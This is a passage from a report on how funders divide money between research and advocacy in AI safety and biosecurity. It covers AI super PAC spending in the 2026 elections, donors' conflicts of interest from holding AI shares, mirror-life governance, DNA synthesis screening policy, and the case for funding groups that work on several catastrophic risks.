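So far, events have favoured ARI's bet. Trahan and Obernolte went on to write the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding requirements in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand even in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The campaign evidently didn't scare either of them away from the subject. But it may not have caused the better terms, since the Hugging Face attack and a Democratic election victory came in between. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

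Concentrating grants on one strategy is risky even when the strategy succeeds. Suppose a strategy has a 40 per cent chance of producing a good law. Five groups that all follow it succeed or fail together, so their combined chance is still 40 per cent. If some of them followed a second strategy with an independent 40 per cent chance, the chance of at least one strategy succeeding would be 64 per cent.

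But political strategies are rarely independent. If a donor had funded one group to support the Trahan-Obernolte draft while ARI campaigned against it, their efforts might have cancelled out. Diversification works better when groups approach different people, such as conservative governors and union leaders, than when they lobby the same committee for opposite votes.

### Election spending and party politics

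Carson also leads Public First, the pro-safeguards election network, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Much of the network's money comes from Anthropic. Its rival, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026).

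Both networks spend through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in federal election records that together they spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. The AI safety field spends about that much on direct advocacy in a year, by the rough estimate given earlier. The Next Web counts $79 million spent by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

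The table shows some of the main races, with figures from The Next Web and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The Next Web's two figures for Bores add up to slightly more than Sledge's total.

| Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | About $15 million for him by Public First, over $8.1 million against him by Leading the Future | Lost the primary |
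| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her by a Public First committee | Won the primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her by committees linked to Leading the Future | Lost her Senate seat |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | About $590,000 for him by Leading the Future | Lost the general election |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 for him by Leading the Future, in the primary | Won the general election |

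It is hard to tell from these results what the money achieved. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, so most of its winners would have won anyway. Its losses in close races came in a year when Democrats won seats across the country. Bores lost although his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept out a prominent critic but didn't replace him with an ally. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

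The money may still have affected candidates whom nobody attacked. Leicht reports that heavy spending by industry led some of them to avoid talking about AI at all. Election results can't show such an effect.

For donors who want a law, the larger danger is that AI safety becomes one party's cause. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after many of them campaigned against technology donors and data centres, and some now promise to investigate technology companies. Public First tried to support both parties, but several of the Republicans it backed lost, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

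A campaign that turned AI safety into a Democratic cause could help win an election but make it harder to pass a law. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so a united Democratic party would still need four Republican senators. If President Trump vetoed an AI safety bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members if everyone voted.

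There are signs that this hasn't happened yet. Members of both parties support requiring the most advanced developers to manage their risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Carson expects AI to force politicians in both parties to be critical of technology in 2028, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. The question combined the two, so many of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than catastrophic risks. Advocates who treat the result as a mandate for AI safety laws could lose Republican allies without gaining much public support.

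### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Berger told Semafor that new wealth from AI could add "in the ballpark of $40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. He was using an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10 per cent of that each year, the total would be $37 billion a year.

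The total depends on the payout rate. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and at that rate the total would be $18.5 billion. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global expects the new donors to stay closer to the minimum.

Only part of the money would go to AI policy. In one early example, a fundraising campaign against factory farming reached out to AI company employees and raised $2.3 million (Fortune, 2026). Even so, 1 per cent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, far more than AI policy advocacy receives now.

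Only half of the condition has been met so far. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion. Its shares fell below $83 within a week but were 45 per cent above that price by December (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In late November, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave it only about a 28 per cent chance of announcing a listing by June 2027 (Teleborsa, *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027*, 2026).

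Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their shares yet either. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), sale restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders and up to a year for the co-founders, although other employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. Much of the money may therefore not be available until mid-2027 or later. Funders have some time to prepare for it, as Leicht urges.

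These donors would be paying for work on laws that could affect their own wealth. Suppose an Anthropic employee has $10 million in shares and plans to give half to charity. If a strict safety law lowered the share price by 10 per cent, the employee would lose $500,000 and so would the charities. Even a donor who did not care about personal wealth would therefore have a reason to hesitate. A donor could also have a financial reason to support a law, if they expected it to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

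Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have faced a smaller version of this conflict. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India they did this so that any large return would go to philanthropy and nobody would think they stood to profit. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Neither they nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI, although the foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017.

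The transfer removes the couple's personal profit, but their philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic does well. The stake was small compared with the roughly $21 billion they held elsewhere, though it is probably worth more now. The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger conflict of interest, since its money for AI safety comes mainly from its stake in OpenAI.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Her example is the $36 million that Coefficient gave Redwood in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate its agents. Her argument overstates the present problem, because most of Coefficient's money comes from the fortune Moskovitz made earlier at Facebook and the software company Asana. Berger also rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". But the dependence would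 grow if Anthropic's staff became major donors. A crash in AI shares could then cut the budgets of the groups that examine AI companies, possibly just after an accident had made their work more urgent.

### Do research grants carry the same risks?

Paying only for research wouldn't have prevented the attacks on donor networks. The Stanford Review's targets included METR and Redwood, whose report on the Hugging Face attack was a technical investigation, and the 2023 article was about a fellowship. Conflicts of interest can be just as serious in research. A donor with AI shares might prefer a study of how people misuse models to a study of whether companies should stop training them, and outsiders wouldn't see which proposal the donor had turned down. Concentrated funding is also a risk in research, because a dominant funder can leave a whole question unstudied. Polarisation is mainly a risk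 of campaigns and elections, although a party that distrusts a donor may also dismiss research the donor funds.

Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict for themselves. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Disclosure also helps critics. The Stanford Review, for example, drew partly on funding details that Encode had made public. Secrecy is usually worse, because people may assume that a hidden tie is improper. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group now alleges that the super PAC broke disclosure rules.

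Recusal goes further by keeping a person with a conflict out of the decision. It works well when a grantmaker's spouse runs an applicant organization, since a colleague can decide instead. It is less effective for a donor who supplies most of the money, because staff may still be influenced by what they think the donor would want. In a small field, strict recusal could also exclude many of the people who know the applicants best.

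Having several donors makes a group less dependent on any one of them. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $200 million, about a fifth of its total, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna (Stanford PACS, 2026). But ten donors who all own Anthropic shares would have the same conflict of interest, and would all lose money if AI shares fell. To protect itself against such a fall, a group needs donors whose wealth comes from somewhere else.

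General support leaves a group free to criticise a company the donor partly owns. The group has less freedom near the end of a grant, when it needs a renewal, so a three-year grant gives more freedom than three one-year grants. Restrictions on a grant can protect the donor's reputation. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it pay for election work, according to Sledge. Such a condition may change little, because the non-profit can use the gift for other costs and spend its unrestricted money on elections. Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

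## How does the choice differ in biosecurity?

Biosecurity aims to prevent dangerous outbreaks, especially engineered ones, and to limit the damage if prevention fails. Funders in this field also choose between research and advocacy, but they work beside government agencies that have dealt with disease for decades. Some of the companies they want regulated are asking for regulation. Funders can also pay for things that protect people directly, such as masks. The main complication is that research meant to prevent an attack can also help someone carry one out.

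### Agencies, allies and opponents

The US government pays for most American research on human pathogens. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that only 25 per cent of this research has no federal funding. Agencies can therefore impose many safety rules by attaching conditions to grants, without waiting for Congress. Private foundations can also pay groups to press agencies for such conditions, since this doesn't count as lobbying. Grant conditions would have little effect on AI, because the leading developers pay for their own research.

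Biosecurity also has older institutions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates from 1998, and Sam Nunn, of the Nunn-Lugar Act, co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001. Both do research and advocacy. For example, the Hopkins centre studies the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and its *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* includes checklists and sample forms to help companies comply with the rules. A funder can expand such institutions instead of creating new ones, but a centre with several established donors might do the same work without the extra grant.

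Policy groups agree more about what to ask for, at least on gene synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for dangerous sequences and check who is placing them. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues for universal screening in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. ARI, an AI policy group, urged Congress in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to write screening into law so that it would survive a change of administration.

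In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, describes the signatories. The AI executives gave up little by supporting the rules, which would bind a different industry.

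The manufacturers' support is more surprising. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, explains it in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, and a rival that skips it may win the sale. A law would impose the same cost on every manufacturer. AI regulation, by contrast, faces organised opposition from groups such as Leading the Future. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count industry support among the reasons screening has gained momentum, but warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

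Resistance in biosecurity seems to come more from scientists whose work the rules would restrict. When the US government tightened its policy on risky pathogen research in July 2026, even some scientists who wanted stricter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Scientists have no super PAC, but officials rely on them for advice, so an advocate could lose more by alienating them than by annoying a company.

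### What Coefficient Giving and Sentinel Bio fund

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals had a category for policy and advocacy, which its AI governance call lacked. It expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. That is a large sum even for Coefficient, whose biosecurity fund has given a little over $260 million in total, across more than 140 grants, according to *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

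Policy was one of Coefficient's four priorities. Another was stopping transmission through protective equipment, air filters and disinfectants. The other two were safeguards on risky technologies, including AI models that could help someone make a weapon, and field-building through fellowships, training and events. Coefficient didn't say how it would divide the money among the four.

In its call, Coefficient gave examples of the advocacy it wanted, including campaigns for government stockpiles of reusable respirators, for enforceable DNA screening laws in the United States and Europe, and for wider use of portable air cleaners. It also listed among its past policy grantees the 501(c)(4) arm of Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that develops protective technology. Coefficient especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete, real-world result, a standard that favours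 a group that gets a government to buy a stockpile over one that publishes a report on stockpiles.

Coefficient could name such goals because many of them seem unlikely to do harm. A respirator works against both natural and engineered pathogens, so there is little uncertainty about whether promoting respirators helps or harms. Much of the research Coefficient invited was similarly practical, such as testing whether people could make effective air filters from household textiles. Its earlier grants supported some more open-ended research. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,420,937 over three years for SecureBio's work on reducing the risks of advanced biotechnology.

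Biosecurity funders can also buy protective equipment themselves instead of funding research or advocacy. For example, a funder might have $1 million to spend on either respirators for essential workers or a campaign for a $100 million government stockpile. If both stockpiles did equal good per dollar, the campaign would be the better choice if it raised the chance of the government purchase by more than 1 percentage point. It might not achieve even that, since the pandemic preparedness advocacy that Coefficient funded after COVID-19 largely failed. Buying the respirators directly would provide some equipment whether or not the government acted.

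Sentinel Bio funds work only on pandemics. Its home page lists three areas: understanding what causes and limits catastrophic pandemics, strengthening safeguards on advanced biotechnology, and improving global preparedness. For one grant, it advised a donor to give the Hopkins centre $1,076,000 in general support for both research and advocacy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*.

Screening is among Sentinel's most urgent priorities. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out Sentinel's goals for 2030. By then, more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should check both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. These goals are specific enough for Sentinel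 to tell whether it has met them.

Sentinel also commissions research to decide what to fund next. In one project described on MATS's *Janika Schmitt* page, researchers would investigate parts of the biotechnology supply chain that Sentinel hasn't yet studied closely. Even a finding that one of these parts isn't worth funding would be useful, because Sentinel is waiting to act on the results.

### Information hazards

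An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A study of how to evade a safeguard could help attackers as well as the people who maintain it. AI safety researchers face this problem too, but it is more serious in biology, where a published method can remain useful to an attacker for decades.

Biosecurity funders have to consider a study's dangers before they commission it. Signatories to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, including Sentinel's chief executive, Claire Qureshi, promise to review a project's biosecurity before funding it and to check on the researchers afterwards. A funder that sees a danger can refuse the project, limit it to defensive work, or agree in advance who will read the results.

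Researchers can also give officials a full account and publish only a summary. This keeps the dangerous details secret, but other experts can't check the work, and another group may unknowingly repeat it. Researchers also need to coordinate, because one careless publication is enough to expose the details. Suppose ten groups each discover the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one will publish is about 40 per cent.

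Biosecurity advocates can't use some of their most persuasive material, because demonstrating how an attack would work might make one more likely. The Center for AI Policy could demonstrate AI risks in Congress, but biosecurity advocates have to talk about consequences and remedies instead, and legislators have to take more on trust. This probably gives institutions with well-known scientists an advantage over new campaign groups.

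Secrecy can also rule out ordinary campaign tactics. One of Sentinel's goals for 2030 is "strategic ambiguity", which means that a bad actor couldn't easily find out which DNA providers might let a dangerous order through. Consumer campaigns normally name the worst companies to shame them into changing, but naming the worst DNA providers would show bad actors where to order. The ambiguity also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Sentinel has met its goals.

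Too much secrecy is also dangerous. RAND's 2026 strategy on mirror life, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, calls secrecy infeasible because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and destabilising because rival countries might suspect each other's motives. But RAND also plans to work with other groups to minimise information hazards in its own research, according to its *Mirror life research trajectories*. The two positions are compatible if researchers discuss the danger openly but limit what they share about the technical steps.

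### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and living things mostly use only one of the two. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that the bacteria could spread unchecked among people, animals and plants.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an MIT Technology Review article, traces how the fear of mirror life became a policy issue. At a workshop in 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to support. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team was looking into the danger around the same time, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose work included the risks of mirror life.

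Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, in 2022. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping one of them would find a mistake, but none did. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's survival. Its members included Kate Adamala, who had shared a government grant to explore mirror-life technology. The group couldn't disprove the hypothesis. The scientists briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments, and in December 2024 they published a warning in the journal *Science* with a 299-page technical report.

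Open Philanthropy paid for the early research, and one of its staff, the structural biologist James Wagstaff, also visited a leading synthetic biologist with Relman to discuss the danger. Wagstaff is also the person named on a 2024 grant for scientists' discussions of the threat, listed in the Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*. Ornes doesn't say who paid for the time of the scientists who wrote the report.

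A critic could reasonably ask whether the funder created the concern it was paying scientists to investigate. But several of the scientists had wanted to build such cells, or had spent years on technology that might help others do so. Their change of mind is better evidence for the concern than the agreement of people who already worked on catastrophic risks.

A wider group of funders has backed work for restraint. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the scientists co-founded, gets money from Coefficient Giving, the Sloan Foundation and others, including the donors behind Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting on safety and governance that drew more than 125 people, supported by the fund and a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. The fund also prompted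 a workshop at the US National Academies and co-organised a summit in Singapore in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

The table shows the results of this by autumn 2026. It is based on Ornes and on *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times opinion piece from the National University of Singapore.

| Body | Position | Force |
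|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | The risks are extraordinarily high, and a global forum should develop rules | Advice |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life | Advice |
| Sloan Foundation and other science funders | No money for research leading to a mirror microorganism | Covers their own grants |
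| US government | No federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Covers federally funded research |

No binding global ban exists, and most of these restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the American rule is a footnote in the July 2026 policy on risky pathogen research. Three days after the policy's release, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had yet to set out policy responses. They may have finished writing before the policy appeared, or they may have missed the footnote.

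Some scientists think the warnings go too far. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature because mirror molecules could become useful medicines. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas doubts that mirror organisms will exist soon or would be a threat if they did. Experiments can't fully settle whether they would be dangerous unless someone creates one.

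Until 2024, research was the scarcer input, especially research that brought different specialists together. Chemists briefly warned about mirror organisms in the 1990s, but hardly anyone followed up. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 workshop. Once experts from several fields had compared what they knew, advocacy was relatively easy, because the scientists could brief governments themselves and were asking them to forgo something nobody yet had and few companies wanted.

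Coefficient Giving claims to have played a "vital role" in addressing the threat. The timing supports this, since it provided funding before most scientists were worried. Chemists had warned of the threat before, and others might have done so again later, but perhaps only after laboratories had invested much more in the goal.

The remaining work needs both research and advocacy. Scientists still disagree about how far research on useful molecules can go before it comes too close to creating a living organism, and diplomats can't negotiate a precise ban until they know what it would cover. Even a perfect definition would achieve little unless major scientific powers, especially China, were willing to adopt it.

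### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification. After scientists chemically synthesised a virus in 2002, private groups started looking for ways to keep dangerous orders from being filled. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, they developed screening software in the mid-2000s, policy analysts recommended common guidelines, and manufacturers formed consortia to apply them. The government then issued guidance of its own. By late 2026 the main American measures stood as follows:

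| Date | Measure | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Federal guidance on screening | Voluntary |
| 2024 | White House framework tying screening to federal research funding | Replaced |
| January 2026 | Senate bill S. 3741, to require screening by DNA providers | Pending |
| August 2026 | House bill H.R. 10197, on the security of DNA synthesis | Pending |
| November 2026 | National policy on screening | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding, with full force in October 2027 |

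President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework in May 2025, but the White House issued it 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new terms. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, whose screening tools the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test. A laboratory that violates the terms can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

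The policy doesn't bind companies or laboratories that receive no federal money, and a later president could revise it. NTI therefore wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term. The existing bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Advocacy has been scarcer than research in biosecurity. Researchers and companies had worked out a usable screening system by 2010, but the government took 14 more years to make it a condition of funding, and Congress still hasn't made it law. Screening had little public support before the 2026 open letter, and the Center for AI Policy was the only group to endorse an earlier screening bill.

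More advocacy might not have worked much sooner, though. Fear that AI could help people design weapons has made screening more urgent to politicians, and advocates couldn't have used that argument in 2010. Research also improved the policy in the meantime. NIST can now build on tests of how well screening tools work, while an early law might have relied on companies' own assurances. Researchers will have to keep those tools effective as AI changes the sequences that customers order.

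The need for advocacy is even clearer abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without saying so. Zakaria and colleagues find that where providers have no mandate to screen, it is often because the government has never considered the issue, not because anyone opposes it. A few briefings in those countries might therefore achieve more than another American study, although Mehta and Hopkins think foreign companies may also adopt screening to keep access to the US market.

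Public money may be the next shortage in the United States. The White House gave NIST much of the work without guaranteeing funds for it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. In the same article, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. A foundation could pay for research on better tests, but a campaign in Congress for NIST's budget would count as lobbying. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also quoted in the article, considers screening necessary but wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

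## When should a funder back a group that works on several risks?

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a biosecurity policy, but AI groups campaign for it too, because AI could help someone design a biological weapon. A multi-risk organisation, which works on two or more catastrophic risks, can handle such overlaps itself. It can be awkward to fund, though, because large funders often keep separate budgets for AI and pandemics and have to decide which to use.

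Backing such a group makes most sense when it raises several risks with the same officials, or when the policies it wants would help in several kinds of disaster. The case is weaker when the group is really a set of small research programmes that share an office.

### From one researcher to RAND

The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, lists the institute's subjects as AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Financial Statements*. The grant total is nearly four times the $7.08 million that Manifund found, so Manifund's figure probably omits some large grants.

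The Future of Life Institute now focuses heavily on AI. Its accounts describe its grants as money for research on keeping AI beneficial, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) opens with AI governance. A donor who cared mainly about nuclear weapons couldn't count on the institute to spend a gift on that risk.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London and Global Shield in Washington work mainly with governments. CLTR advises on AI and biological risks. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* describes a £4 million grant over three years, with up to £3 million more to match money the centre raised elsewhere. Global Shield seeks policies that address every form of global catastrophic risk, according to Idealist's *Global Shield*. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* lists two grants totalling $2.32 million over two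 years, initially for work in the United States and Australia. Open Philanthropy therefore gave each group between $1 million and $2 million a year, before any matching.

Research centres vary much more in size. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million and lists US security and health agencies among its largest clients. RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division covers AI, biological threats, climate change and strategic competition through several centres, each with its own director.

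The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) had about 1.5 full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000 in 2018, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*. With those resources, it published six papers and led an effort to inform Congress about AI and national security. Its core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022, but by the end of 2024 only the executive director, Seth Baum, was left.

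### What a funder gains

A group that works with governments can use the same contacts for several risks. Officials who plan for emergencies have to think about pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, so a group that has helped them with one can more easily get them to listen about another.

The Institute for Progress is a think tank with an even wider range. Under Caleb Watney it worked on AI, high-skilled immigration and how governments fund science. Coefficient Giving thinks it influenced policy in all of these areas, but Coefficient Giving funded the institute and gave this assessment on the day it announced that it had hired the institute's co-founder. Watney argues that "good outcomes are correlated", because almost every policy goal depends on capable institutions.

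Some policies would help in any disaster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* argues for legislation to prepare the whole US government for natural and man-made catastrophes. It notes that COVID-19 cost the country over $16 trillion, while the White House thought $65 billion would help prevent the next pandemic. Those figures support spending on pandemic prevention, which a specialist group could request just as well. A multi-risk group is more useful for measures that no specialist has much reason to push for, such as a single government assessment of all catastrophic risks.

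Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* credits Global Shield with congressional action that led to such an assessment, which RAND wrote for the Department of Homeland Security. But Congress ordered the assessment in a December 2022 law, apparently before Global Shield existed, so the group may have done more to shape what followed than to pass the law. Founders Pledge also had an interest in the claim, because its fund and six of its members had given $550,000 to launch the group.

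Multi-risk groups can also study how one risk affects another. RAND built its Center on AI, Security, and Technology on the work of two earlier centres, one for technology and security and one for biological threats. The new centre studies how AI could help people misuse biology.

A group that specializes in one risk may also miss the ways its policies make other risks worse. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) warns that work on one risk can increase another. For example, tighter controls on selling AI chips to China might slow the development of dangerous models there but make Chinese officials less willing to talk about nuclear weapons. A group that worked on both risks would have a reason to weigh one effect against the other.

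Working on several risks can help a group survive when funders lose interest in one of them. Manhattan Project scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn about nuclear weapons. It now also covers climate change, biosecurity and AI, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work in 2023, a group that covered other subjects could at least look for donors to support that work.

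Working on several risks didn't protect the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Future of Life Institute owes its security mainly to one donor. Part of Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift serves as an endowment, according to the institute's *Finances*. Nearly all of the institute's 2025 income came from a related organisation, the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. A funder focused on nuclear risk also gains little if a group survives by dropping its nuclear work.

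### What breadth costs

The most obvious drawback of covering several risks is thinner expertise. In 2024 GCRI published work on the origin of COVID-19, on climate change and on whether language models could take over the world. One or two people can hardly keep up with specialists in all three fields, whereas RAND can hire specialists in each. A group with five policy staff and three risks has fewer than two people per risk, so it may lose half its knowledge of a subject when someone leaves. GCRI's co-founder and director of research left for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024.

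In the United States, backing one group that works on several risks can also reduce the amount of lobbying that charities can do, because three small independent charities are legally allowed to lobby more in total than one large charity with the same budget as all three combined.

A broad group's requests can compete for attention. If it uses a 20-minute meeting with a legislator to ask for AI testing, a respirator stockpile and a nuclear hotline, the legislator may remember none of them. But separate groups hinder each other too. After Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of organisations each worked out their own response, and Founders Pledge reports duplicated effort and contradictory public messages.

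Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that helps about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity share information and plan together. By funding this kind of coordination, a funder can get some of the benefits of a multi-risk group while leaving specialist groups independent.

A political fight over one issue can damage a group's work on another. Founders Pledge also gave CLTR $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, because it thought political support for them had weakened. If CLTR's campaign annoyed ministers, they might listen less to its advice on pandemics. There is no sign that this has happened, but a group that worked only on biosecurity wouldn't face this risk.

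Finally, a group can move money between causes. Suppose it has $1 million of unrestricted money and spends half on AI and half on pandemics. A biosecurity fund then gives it $300,000 for pandemic work only. If the group shifts $300,000 of its own money to AI, it still spends $500,000 on pandemics, so in effect the biosecurity fund has paid for AI work. The fund can prevent this by requiring the group to spend at least $800,000 on pandemics in total, but it then has to check the whole budget.

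A group that works on several catastrophic risks is likely to be drawn towards AI, because most of the money is there. ORCG, one such group, complained about this in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*. It welcomed the boom in AI safety funding but asked donors to support its work on pandemics and on food supplies after a disaster that blocks sunlight, which it considered underfunded.

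### Which budget should pay?

When Open Philanthropy listed its AI governance grants in 2020, it had to estimate how much of each grant actually supported AI governance. It sorted the 37 grants into three bands:

| Share for AI governance | Number of grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 per cent | 22 | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; GovAI |
| 35 to 90 per cent | 4 | OpenAI; AI Impacts |
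| Under 35 per cent | 11 | General grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute |

Open Philanthropy called these estimates "just guesses" and gave them no official role in its budgeting. The bands are wide. The AI governance share of OpenAI's $30 million grant could have been anything from $10.5 million to $27 million. A low share doesn't mean the rest went to other risks, since some grantees also did technical AI research.

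An invented example shows why the guess matters. A group that spends $2 million a year asks three funds for money, each with a funding bar of 25 units of benefit per $1 million. The group must therefore produce at least 50 units a year to be worth its cost.

| Fund | Benefit from the group's work | Most the fund would pay | Payment if the funds share costs by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 units | $1.2 million | $1 million |
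| Pandemics | 25 units | $1 million | $833,000 |
| Nuclear war | 5 units | $200,000 | $167,000 |
| Total | 60 units | $2.4 million | $2 million |

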